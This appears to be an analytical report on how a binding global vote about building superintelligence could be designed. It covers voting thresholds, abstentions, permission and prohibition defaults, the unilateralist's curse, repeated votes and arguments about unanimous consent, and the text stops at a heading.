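# Decision rules and voting weights for a global verdict on superintelligence

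## What would a global verdict decide, and what is a voting rule made of?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people want it built because they expect it to bring cures and great wealth, while others oppose it because they fear that humans would lose control of it and might die as a result. A global verdict would be a single collective decision, binding on everyone, about whether anybody may build it. At present, companies and governments each decide this for themselves.

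The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that once humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level, it should take a long pause to work out what is of value before starting irreversible projects. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *long reflection* lists suggested lengths for this pause, from centuries to millions of years. Applied to superintelligence, the idea would mean that the world permits only limited AI tools for some period while humanity deliberates, then votes on whether to build superintelligence. This assumes that somebody is already enforcing the limit on tools, since otherwise a single company could make the vote pointless before it took place.

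### The parts of a voting rule

A complete voting rule has six parts: the question, the voters, the weight of each vote, the threshold, the treatment of abstentions and the default. People tend to name a rule by only one of them, the threshold ("a two-thirds majority").

The wording of the question matters because a government could sensibly answer no to "May anyone build superintelligence?" and yes to "May this consortium build it, under these safeguards?" The voters might be states, as in most international bodies, or individual people in a worldwide referendum. Voting weight is the number of votes each participant casts, which is one for every state in the United Nations General Assembly.

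The threshold is the share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. A simple majority is more than half of the votes cast for or against. A supermajority is a fixed share above one half, such as two-thirds or 85%. The threshold also determines the size of a blocking minority, a group just large enough to stop a proposal, which can be a single member. According to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review by the research group Forethought, some decisions at the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes, and the United States alone holds enough to block them because voting weight there depends largely on the size of a country's economy.

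The treatment of abstentions is easy to overlook, but it can decide whether a proposal passes. The legal scholar Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, points out that "a majority" is incomplete until someone specifies what it is a majority of. Suppose that in a 100-member body, 40 members vote yes, 20 vote no, and 40 abstain or don't attend. If only the votes cast count, the proposal passes by 40 to 20, even with a two-thirds threshold. If the rule requires a majority of all members, the proposal needs 51 votes and fails. In this example, the choice of what to count matters more than raising the threshold from one half to two-thirds.

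This has happened with real stakes. When the US Senate voted on the Twelfth Amendment to the Constitution, it had 34 members, of whom 22 voted for, 10 voted against and two did not vote. Two-thirds of the 32 votes cast is 21⅓, so 22 was enough. Two-thirds of the whole membership is 22⅔, and by that count the amendment would have failed by one vote. (It passed.)

Under a rule that counts all members, an abstention has the same effect as a no. Vermeule adds that abstaining can hide opposition, since an abstainer can always claim some other reason for not voting. In a vote on superintelligence, a government afraid of offending a powerful ally could abstain and so help defeat a proposal without voting against it.

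The last part is the default, which determines whether building superintelligence is allowed if no proposal wins enough votes. Building might be forbidden until enough votes allow it (a permission rule) or allowed until enough votes forbid it (a prohibition rule).

### The same ballots under different rules

Unanimity means that every voter must vote in favour. Consensus means that a body adopts a proposal without a vote if nobody formally objects. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Payton 2010) gives the World Trade Organization as an example of the strict version of consensus. A decision stands there if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so members who stay silent or are absent do not block it.

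Suppose five countries, A to E, have one vote each on a proposal to permit building superintelligence. A, B and C vote yes. D votes no, and would object formally if there were no vote. E abstains.

| Rule | What the proposal needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the 4 votes cast: 3 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 3 of 4 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all members | 4 of 5 | Fails |
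| 85% of votes cast | 4 of 4 | Fails |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails, because of D |
| Unanimity | 5 of 5 | Fails, because of D and E |

All five voters in this example hold the same views in every row. If D disliked the proposal but kept quiet, the five would adopt it by consensus, but it would still fall two votes short of unanimity. Weights can also reverse the result. If D has five votes and the others have one each, the proposal loses five to three even under a simple majority.

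The size of the blocking minority also changes. If all five countries vote with equal weights, three can stop a proposal under a simple majority and two can under a two-thirds rule. Under an 85% rule one is enough, so every voter in a group this small has a veto.

Consensus and unanimity differ more in practice than their definitions suggest. Payton reports that the General Assembly adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, and every government can hardly favour all of them. A state that expects to lose a vote may see little point in forcing one, though sometimes a few do so anyway. On one resolution about a report of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Assembly voted 146 to none, with Cuba, Iraq, Jordan, Sudan and Yemen abstaining to put their disapproval on record.

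### How international organisations choose

Governments once took unanimity for granted because they reasoned that states were equal sovereigns, so no conference could impose a decision on a state that refused it. The exceptions came from bodies with practical work to do. Weighted voting seems to have begun with an international shipping commission on the Rhine, founded in 1804, whose members had unequal votes when they chose a chief inspector (Zamora 1980, *Voting in International Economic Organizations*). During the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the international technical unions began to decide by majority. Forethought gives three reasons for this: unanimity was unworkable, the unions' powers were narrow enough that governments risked little by giving up a veto, and their delegates were often technical experts, who accepted defeat more readily than diplomats did.

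After the First World War, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, returned to the older principle of unanimity. Lord Robert Cecil, a British delegate who helped draft its founding treaty, held that all international decisions "must by the nature of things be unanimous". The League's Council adopted the rule out of respect for its members' sovereignty, as the UN's Geneva office explains. The League came to rely more and more on procedures that let a majority decide, according to Zamora, and its failure to resolve the conflicts it was created to address discredited unanimity among some legal scholars. After the Second World War, the founders of the UN gave the General Assembly majority voting, while the founders of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank chose weighted votes.

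Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, recorded the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought reads their table as showing that roughly 45% started with majority voting, 35% with unanimity and 20% with weighted voting.

Those percentages are rough. Each organisation gets a single code, for the ordinary business of its highest body, although many organisations use stricter rules for amendments or money. "Majority" includes supermajorities, though in most cases the rule is a simple majority. Consensus has no category of its own. Unanimity became less common over the two centuries as a whole, but among organisations founded after 1944 it became more common relative to majority voting as the decades passed, once Blake and Payton allow for differences in size and subject.

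In their statistical model, a focus on international security raises the probability of a unanimity rule by 48 percentage points, while a larger membership lowers it. For organisations outside security and economics, the estimated probability of unanimity falls from about one half with five founding members to about a quarter with fifteen, and is close to zero above forty. A body that decided on superintelligence would deal with security, which makes unanimity more likely, but would have something like 190 members, which makes it less likely. Its size would also put it at the extreme end of the data, since half of the organisations began with fewer than ten members.

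Weighted voting is most common in bodies that cannot function without particular members, above all banks and funds, which need states with money to lend. In the model, being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points. States with money to lend can credibly threaten to stay out, so the others give them extra votes to get them to join. The states that host the leading AI companies could make the same threat.

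### The cost of agreeing and the risk of being outvoted

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that the difficulty of picking the fairest voting rule and using it everywhere is more intellectual than political. A good rule has to let the group make efficient decisions and protect each member's legitimate interests, and these aims conflict. They describe the conflict in terms of decision costs and exploitation costs. Raising the voting threshold increases decision costs, because more states must agree, but reduces exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted.

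The example of the five countries illustrates both problems. Suppose a proposal gives A, B and C a gain of 2 each, while D and E lose 5 each. The group loses 4 overall, yet the proposal passes by three votes to two under a simple majority. The majority exploits the minority and destroys value in doing so. Now suppose another proposal gives A, B, C and D a gain of 5 each, while E loses 2. The group gains 18 overall, but under unanimity E will refuse. The others could pay E to agree, and any sum above 2 would leave it better off, but E has a strong incentive to hold out for much more. Even a country that stood to gain could withhold its consent to demand payment.

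Suppose a decision needs *k* votes out of *n*. Let *D*(*k*) be the expected cost of reaching decisions and *E*(*k*) the expected cost of exploitation. As *k* rises, *D* rises and *E* falls, and the best threshold is the *k* that minimises *D*(*k*) + *E*(*k*). Members with similar interests have less to fear from one another, so they can accept a lower threshold. Posner and Sykes expect to find lower thresholds among organisations of similar states.

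For superintelligence, neither curve is easy to draw. States' interests differ widely, and a state on the losing side might believe it had lost everything, which argues for a high threshold. But the harm from deadlock depends on what happens by default, and that may be the outcome one camp wants. A deeper problem is that the sum treats gains and losses as quantities that can be added across countries, which is doubtful when some voters expect prosperity from a decision and others expect extinction.

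### Who could hold the vote

No existing body has the authority to hold a global verdict. The General Assembly comes closest in membership, and it decides by majority, with one vote for each state, but its resolutions on a matter like this would not bind anyone. According to Forethought, powerful states foresaw that the majority would often outvote them there, so they made sure that the resolutions would be non-binding. The Security Council can bind every UN member on questions of security, but a decision needs nine votes in favour, and any one of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France) can veto it. The Council also has only fifteen members, so even if it did forbid superintelligence, the verdict would be that of fifteen governments at most.

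A binding vote of all states, or of all people, would therefore need a new agreement, and governments would have to settle its voting rule before anyone could vote. A comparison of the possible rules has to draw on proposals for AI treaties and on precedents from intergovernmental organisations for trade, money, the seabed and nuclear energy.

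## What happens if the vote falls short?

When a vote falls short, the outcome depends on whether the proposal was to allow building superintelligence or to forbid it. Suppose 60% of the votes favour building, 40% oppose it, and a proposal needs two-thirds to pass. Under a permission rule, the proposal to allow building fails with 60%, so nobody may build. Under a prohibition rule, the proposal to forbid building fails with 40%, so building goes ahead.

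A high threshold protects whatever happens by default when a vote fails. It sounds cautious because people picture it blocking the dangerous act, but a government that wanted to build superintelligence could happily accept a very strict threshold for banning it.

Let *s* be the share of votes in favour of building and *q* the threshold. Under a permission rule, building goes ahead if *s* is at least *q*. Under a prohibition rule, it goes ahead if the opponents' share, 1 − *s*, is less than *q*. When *s* lies between 1 − *q* and *q*, the two rules give opposite results.

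| Threshold | Support for building at which the default decides |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | An exact tie |
| Two-thirds | Between one-third and two-thirds |
| 85% | Between 15% and 85% |
| Unanimity | Anything short of complete agreement |

If the threshold is a share of all members, abstentions widen the range of vote splits in which the default applies. Suppose 45 members of a 100-member body want to allow building superintelligence, 35 want to forbid it and 20 abstain. Neither side can reach 51, so the default applies even under a simple majority.

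If 193 states vote with equal weights under a two-thirds rule, 65 can block a proposal. Those 65 could keep the other states from building superintelligence under a permission rule, which forbids building it unless a vote approves. Under a prohibition rule, which allows building it unless a vote bans it, the same 65 could block the ban.

### One yes is enough

No treaty forbids superintelligence, so by default any state or company able to build it may do so. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Tegmark argued that an American company that developed superintelligence could release it without breaking any law, because it had no safety standards to meet. Tegmark is an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against a race to superintelligence. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action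 Plan, replied that the company would still be liable in the civil courts for any harm, but conceded that liability would not help if everyone were dead.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Congress had done little to rein in the AI industry by September 2026 and that the bill faced long odds. World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint the same month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said practical solutions were needed.

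Today's arrangement works like a lopsided voting rule. If ten developers are able to build superintelligence, a single yes is enough to build it, so preventing it requires all ten to keep voting no.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed why this leads to too much action even when everyone means well. In a simple example, several actors can each carry out a project alone, and each cares only about the common good. The project is harmful, with a true value of −1, but none of them knows this. Each actor estimates the value with a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

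Let *p* be the chance that one actor makes an error big enough that it goes ahead. If the errors are independent, the chance that all *N* actors hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%.

| Independent actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
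| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Of these actors, the one that goes ahead is the one that most overestimated the project, though none of them is reckless or greedy. Ball said in the debate that the leading AI companies probably wouldn't release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government. He may well be right, but a careful company can still misjudge its own model. Tegmark replied that the makers of the drug thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects.

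If five such actors decide by simple majority, a harmful project goes ahead only if at least three make the same mistake. The chance of that is about 3%, compared with 58% if each can act alone. Unanimity would make a mistaken permission rarer still, but it would also let one mistaken actor block a good project. If the project's true value is +1, each of the five has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the chance that at least one vetoes it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes in the UN Security Council, and treaties that every signatory must ratify, as the same curse in reverse.

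The formula applies only roughly to real developers. Their errors are surely not independent, since they read the same research and hire one another's staff, so ten companies may amount to only three or four separate judgments. That lowers the chance that at least one will act, but commercial and military rivalry raises it by giving developers reasons to act that the model leaves out.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that an actor who knows about the curse can also correct for it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the project is as likely to be good as bad, and each of four actors does best to go ahead only if it estimates the project's value to be above 1, instead of above zero. But each actor has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to make the same correction.

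Another critic, in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their case for holding back. That is a fair point about inventions in general, but it has less force for a project that might kill everyone, because any record people can consult contains only risks that humanity survived.

The remedy that best fits a global verdict appears in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, where Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest that actors hand the decision to the group or to an existing institution. Under their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", a developer could still believe the others were wrong but would not act on that belief. They note that even an absurd rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, because there would be only one decision to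 get wrong. Most of the benefit comes from everyone obeying the same verdict, and the choice of voting rule matters only once they do.

### The Superintelligence Statement as a rule

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 70,000 people, would reverse today's default. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and for governments to keep the prohibition in place until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable. In the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

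In this report's terms, this is a permission rule with two conditions. It sets the default and outlines the question, but it doesn't specify a threshold, an electorate or who judges whether the conditions are met.

The outcome could depend on how "broad consensus" and "public buy-in" are defined. Suppose someone polls 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 600 think superintelligence would be safe, 100 think it would not, and 300 don't know. Those who think it would be safe make up 86% of researchers with an opinion but only 60% of everyone polled, so whether there is a broad consensus could depend on how the undecided are counted. Somebody would also have to decide whether employees of AI companies count as scientists. Public buy-in is vaguer still, since it could mean a majority of the world's people, a majority in every country, or a run of favourable opinion polls in the United States.

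The two conditions for lifting the prohibition are necessary but not sufficient. Under the wording "not lifted before", a government could agree that both hold and still keep the prohibition. Building also remains legal until the prohibition comes into force, so the signatories would have to win a vote to prohibit it before any rule requiring a vote to permit it could apply. If both votes required two-thirds, the threshold that would make the ban hard to lift would also make it hard to pass.

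Small changes of wording also matter. In March 2026 a coalition that included trade unions, religious groups and AI safety organisations issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The version on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' campaign page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions, but the condition on safety is now consensus that superintelligence *can* be built safely, rather than that it *will* be. This is weaker, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists while doubting that the leading company would use it.

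American bills show what a more complete rule looks like. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction of new data centres until legislation safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. Congress would decide when the moratorium ends, and it already has members, voting weights and thresholds. The summary of a later bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, lists no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence, though a later Congress could repeal the act like any other law.

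### Would anyone sign the working version?

Ball objected that people could sign the Statement comfortably only because it left out the details. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Ball's view that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". A law would have to define superintelligence, and Ball expects the definition to cover systems that most people would want, such as one that solves outstanding math problems and speeds up science without threatening anyone. Enforcement would have to be global, and he fears the power of whatever body enforced the law.

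His sharpest point concerns the condition for lifting the ban. Researchers cannot find out by pure thought whether superintelligence is safe, he argues. Somebody has to build at least large parts of it and test them in a confined setting. If the ban forbids this to everyone, the evidence never arrives and the temporary prohibition becomes permanent. If the ban exempts one approved group, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. (Ball remarked that he would have kept quiet about a statement that said "never". Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised by this, since he had assumed that the conditions were there to win over people like Ball.)

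Ball also said in the debate that if the nine justices of the US Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he expected they would clear a useful one unanimously. But if a board of union representatives and other interested parties were asked whether the same model might eliminate jobs or be dangerous in some way, he said, they might well block it. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and proposed starting with a single narrow requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that their system will not overthrow the US government.

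In reply to Ball, Tegmark compared the Statement to early calls for a ban on child labour, whose supporters did not begin by defining "child" or "labour". He argued that people first establish that most of them want a restriction and experts then draft it, so the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He also said that a law does not need to define superintelligence. Regulators could list unacceptable harms and require the company to show that the risk is low enough, just as the builder of a nuclear reactor must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years.

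The blogger Scott Alexander asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz makes the same point, arguing that a policy of building superintelligence as soon as anyone can would also be unappealing to sign. He doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out in detail how the Statement's prohibition could work as a treaty. The treaty would ban training any AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that many models already exceed. Training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored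 facility, and some kinds of AI research would become illegal. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement, and the halt might last decades.

This supports Ball to a fair extent. Scher and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, the United States would give up its lead, and the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative carries a substantial risk of extinction. Their treaty does avoid the approved monopoly, since nobody may train above the limit. The two sides disagree on Ball's question about evidence. The Statement is a permission rule that could one day be satisfied if theory and experiments on weaker systems can show that superintelligence would be safe, but it amounts to a permanent ban if only superintelligence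 itself can supply the evidence.

### Voting again after a no

If a proposal to allow superintelligence fails, its supporters can bring it back the following year, but if one passes and somebody builds a system that humans cannot control, no later vote can undo the mistake. Under a permission rule, opponents therefore have to win every vote to keep superintelligence from being allowed.

Suppose the world votes every year and each vote has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that fifty votes all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. The chance of at least one passing is already about even after fourteen years. This is the formula for the unilateralist's curse again, with years in place of actors. Keeping the fifty-year chance down to 5% would require each vote to have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

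This result depends heavily on the assumption that votes are independent, but governments mostly vote as they did the year before. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the world is firmly opposed and no vote ever passes, and an even chance that each vote has a 10% chance of passing. An outside observer would still give the first vote a 5% chance, but the chance of a permission within fifty years would be about 50%. Repeating the vote is dangerous to the extent that votes swing for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as a change of government in a few large countries.

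Prohibition rules have a similar problem. Supporters of a ban can also try again each year, but only until somebody builds superintelligence. If each vote has a 5% chance of passing, and in each year without a ban there is a 10% chance that a developer succeeds, the ban comes first only about one time in three.

A permission rule could limit the number of attempts or require a second vote to confirm the first. Either change would have a large effect, again assuming an independent 5% chance per vote.

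| Arrangement | Chance of final permission within 50 years |
|---|---|
| One vote a year | 92% |
| One vote every ten years | 23% |
| One vote a year, with two passes in a row required | 11% |

The figure for confirmation makes it look better than it is, because the mood behind the first vote may easily last another year. Confirmation works better if the two votes are far enough apart for governments to change and new evidence to come in. Under a limit on new votes, if researchers find a convincing safety method a year after a failed vote, the world must wait nine more years to use it, unless the rule lets somebody reopen the question early. Whoever can do so holds a good deal of power.

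A waiting period between the vote and the start of building resembles a milder form of confirmation, but its effect depends on what happens when it ends, which can differ between two treaties that both promise "a five-year waiting period." If the permission takes effect unless a new vote cancels it, the default becomes building, and a high threshold protects the permission. If the permission lapses unless a new vote confirms it, the default is still not to build.

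Voters would also adapt to the schedule. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that can adopt an irreversible project now or postpone the decision. At first, each voter knows only whether the project would benefit them in the first period. If the group waits, voters learn whether it would benefit them in the second period and then vote again. A high threshold makes a bad project likely to fail at the second vote, so voters can safely wait. But it also makes a good project likely to fail then, so some people vote for it now even though it would leave them worse off in the first period.

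On balance, the option to wait makes a supermajority the best rule, at roughly two-thirds in the model's main case. But a group can be worse off with that option than without it. The model has only two periods and modest losses, so it does not cover a gamble with extinction. Still, it gives a reason to expect that a government might vote yes early if it thought permission would be harder to win later.

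### What a delay costs

A no vote is final for many individuals, even though it looks safe because the world can revisit it. If superintelligence would cure ageing and most diseases, people who die during a ten-year delay lose that chance for good. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Suppose, for example, that someone expects to live another 40 years, a successful superintelligence would extend this to 400, and a failed one would kill them at once. The gamble would increase their expected years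 of life at any risk of death below 90%.

Few people would take those odds, and expected years are a crude measure of what a person wants. Bostrom's fuller models account for the lower value of each extra year and for progress in safety. For many settings, the best policy in these models is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

The largest omission is people not yet born. In a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he left out the perspective of minimising the risk to humanity as a whole and that a full judgment would have to include it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the argument for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. A brief pause just before deployment would also be difficult in practice, because it requires somebody with the authority to stop every developer at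 that moment, and under today's default nobody has it.

Even so, the argument weakens the idea that a permission rule merely keeps options open, because the rule keeps them open for humanity but not for every voter. If the rule allowed only one vote every ten years, a single refusal might well be permanent for an eighty-year-old.

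## Should everyone have to agree?

The best argument for unanimity is that nobody should have to face a risk of death they haven't accepted. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

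Now suppose two of the three passengers want to jump. Most people would say the third can still refuse, because being outnumbered doesn't oblige anyone to gamble with their life. Only a unanimity rule gives every passenger that protection.

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made an economic version of the argument in 1896. He wanted parliaments to approve each public service together with the taxes to pay for it, and to do so almost unanimously. If a service was worth more than it cost, some division of the taxes would leave everyone better off. A proposal that couldn't win general agreement was therefore probably a way for some people to spend other people's money. The American economist James Buchanan built on this idea. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that he saw unanimity as the political counterpart of a market exchange, which goes ahead only if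 everyone involved agrees. Under any weaker rule, some people can impose burdens on others who haven't consented.

### The two cost curves

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), sets out the trade-off that Posner and Sykes later applied to international organisations. It takes the viewpoint of one person choosing a rule before knowing who will be on the winning side.

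One of their two curves shows decision-making costs, and the other shows external costs, which Posner and Sykes call exploitation costs. External costs are highest when any single member can commit the group, and they fall to zero under unanimity, because each member would block any decision that harmed them.

Superintelligence today closely resembles the high end of the external-cost curve. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order repairs to their own street at everyone's expense. Each resident weighs the whole benefit against a small part of the cost, so the town repairs far too many streets. A company that builds superintelligence would likewise collect much of the profit and bear only a small part of the risk, so it would have reason to accept too much danger even if it estimated that danger correctly.

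Reaching a decision takes much more time and effort as the rule nears unanimity, because of bargaining. If a proposal needs only some of the votes, its supporters can replace a member who asks for too much, but if it needs every vote, each member can try to claim the entire benefit in exchange for consent. Buchanan and Tullock expect the biggest rewards to go to whoever seems most stubborn and unreasonable, and think a large group would almost never agree. If each of 193 states demanded a tenth of the gains from superintelligence, they would together demand more than nineteen times the gains available.

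Even so, Buchanan and Tullock think a person could rationally insist on something close to unanimity when a decision might do them severe damage. Their example is a zoning board that needs nearly all the neighbours to agree before it lets an owner use a plot differently. In cases like this, external costs stay high until the rule is close to unanimity. Superintelligence seems to fit, since the possible damage includes death.

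This reasoning protects rights that people already have, but the two sides disagree about what those rights are. An AI company could say that a ban would take away its right to do research, so the ban should need its consent. Somebody who fears superintelligence could say that the company is putting their life at risk, so it should need their consent. We can't use the cost curves to decide which of them should have the veto.

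The political theorists Brian Barry and Douglas Rae criticised unanimity for favouring whatever is already in place. Barry's example, from *Political Argument* (1965), is a railway compartment with five passengers and no sign about smoking. If they may smoke until all five agree to forbid it, one smoker can fill the compartment with smoke. If they may smoke only once all five agree to allow it, one non-smoker can stop the other four. Under a unanimity rule, a single holdout could likewise keep superintelligence permitted or prohibited, depending on which was the default.

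Rae asked which threshold gives a voter the best chance of getting the result they want, if everyone is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it. The answer is a simple majority. With five voters, each loses 31% of the time under a simple majority and 47% of the time under unanimity. A rule that lets any one voter commit the whole group also gives 47%, so unanimity is no better by this measure. But the measure counts every loss equally. Someone who would much rather miss out on the benefits of superintelligence than be exposed to a risk of death has good reason to accept missing out more often to avoid that risk.

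### Is universal consent possible?

Roughly two billion of the people at risk are children, who are too young to give meaningful consent. Adults might not be able to give it either. According to Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control advanced AI because nobody can understand how it works or predict what it will do. If he is right, adults couldn't give informed consent to superintelligence, because nobody could tell them what they were agreeing to. Building it would then be an experiment on people who had not validly consented, even if all of them had voted yes.

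Häggström draws a different conclusion. He starts from a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described for engineering projects. If everyone has a veto, nobody can carry out a project that affects many people, and technological progress stops. If some people have no veto, they can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström accepts that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit such projects, but he denies that this leaves AI companies free to go ahead. He thinks they need the collective consent of the population, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

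This weaker position is reasonable, but it gives up what made the taxi example persuasive, because a voter who refuses the gamble and is outvoted still faces the same risk as everyone else.

The retreat may not be necessary. Hansson's dilemma is decisive for ordinary risks. Every driver slightly endangers every pedestrian, and nobody could drive to work if they first needed every pedestrian's permission. But a rule that required everyone's consent only for risks of human extinction would affect very few activities. People could go on driving, building bridges and developing most medicines. The first nuclear test, in 1945, might have required such consent. Physicists on the project had studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely but still recommended more work on the question.

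The rule would still have to ignore very small risks. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He would dismiss a chance of 1 in 10^30, but one in a million is harder to dismiss, because with eight billion lives at stake it means 8,000 expected deaths. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has set his own limit at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. The limit would have to cover AI development as a whole, and someone other than the developers would have to estimate the risk, since developers would be tempted to place their own systems just below the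 limit.

Ordinary risks also have features that partly make up for the lack of consent. Drivers are pedestrians too, they carry insurance, and most people benefit from living in a society with cars. Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be put at risk, and that others may override it only within a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of those exposed. Superintelligence might meet part of this test if everyone shared in its benefits. But nobody can insure against extinction or move out of its reach, and a company that takes the risk on behalf of the world doesn't accept a similar risk from anyone in return.

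So a consent rule limited to extinction risk would not make ordinary life impossible, but it would amount to a permanent ban on superintelligence, because someone among eight billion people will always refuse. People who think superintelligence should never exist may be content with that, but they would do better to argue openly for a ban than to propose a vote that could never pass.

A ban could not win everyone's consent either. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that humans have a duty to create superintelligent "mind children" and opposes any ban on principle, adding that "if every voice must be counted, then ours must also be counted". A defender of the consent argument could reply that stopping the writer from building superintelligence doesn't endanger his life, while letting him build it might endanger everyone else's. I don't see an equally easy reply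 to a dying patient who believes that superintelligence would save them.

### The odds of 193 approvals

Governments would be much easier to consult than eight billion people, since the UN has only 193 member states. But a government can vote yes on behalf of millions of citizens who would have refused, so a unanimous vote of governments isn't universal consent. Requiring governments to be unanimous fits the older argument from sovereignty better than it fits the taxi example.

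Even among states, unanimity is very hard to reach. If each of *n* states approves independently with probability *p*, the chance that all approve is *p*^*n*.

| Chance that each state approves | Chance that all 193 approve |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 1 in 700 million |
| 95% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 99% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 82% |

Each state would have to be about 99.6% likely to approve for the proposal to have an even chance of success. The figures are the same whether the proposal is to allow superintelligence or to ban it.

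Real governments don't decide independently, however. They follow allies, vote in regional groups and read the same scientific reports. If the 193 states formed 20 blocs that always voted together, and each bloc had a 99% chance of approving, the chance of unanimity would rise from 14% to 82%.

But coordination cannot raise the chance of unanimity above the chance that the most reluctant state approves. If 192 governments are certain to vote yes and the last is 30% likely to, the chance of unanimity is 30%. Bargaining may lower it further. As approvals approach 193, each missing vote becomes more valuable, and a government that had always meant to approve may wait to see what the others will offer.

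### Why consensus is easier to reach

Consensus is much easier to reach than a unanimous yes vote because states only have to refrain from objecting. Suppose each of the 193 states has a 10% chance of disliking a proposal, and a state that dislikes it objects openly only one time in twenty. If states never vote for a proposal they dislike, the chance of a unanimous yes vote is about one in 700 million. Under consensus, each state has only a 0.5% chance of objecting, so the proposal has a 38% chance of passing.

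States keep quiet about their objections for many reasons. A state that objects may annoy its allies or be blamed for wrecking a conference, and a small delegation may not want to be the only one objecting at four in the morning. At the climate conference in Cancún in 2010, several delegates said privately that another failure would damage the whole UN process. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows these talks, reports that many developing countries went along with the drafts in this "all or nothing" atmosphere despite their concerns.

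Silence of this kind is weak evidence of consent. A patient who signs a form because everyone in the room is waiting hasn't given the kind of consent doctors care about, and the same seems true of a government that stays silent under similar pressure. If everyone's agreement is required because nobody should be put at risk without consent, then consensus solves the practical problem partly by accepting something weaker than consent.

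### Three sets of talks

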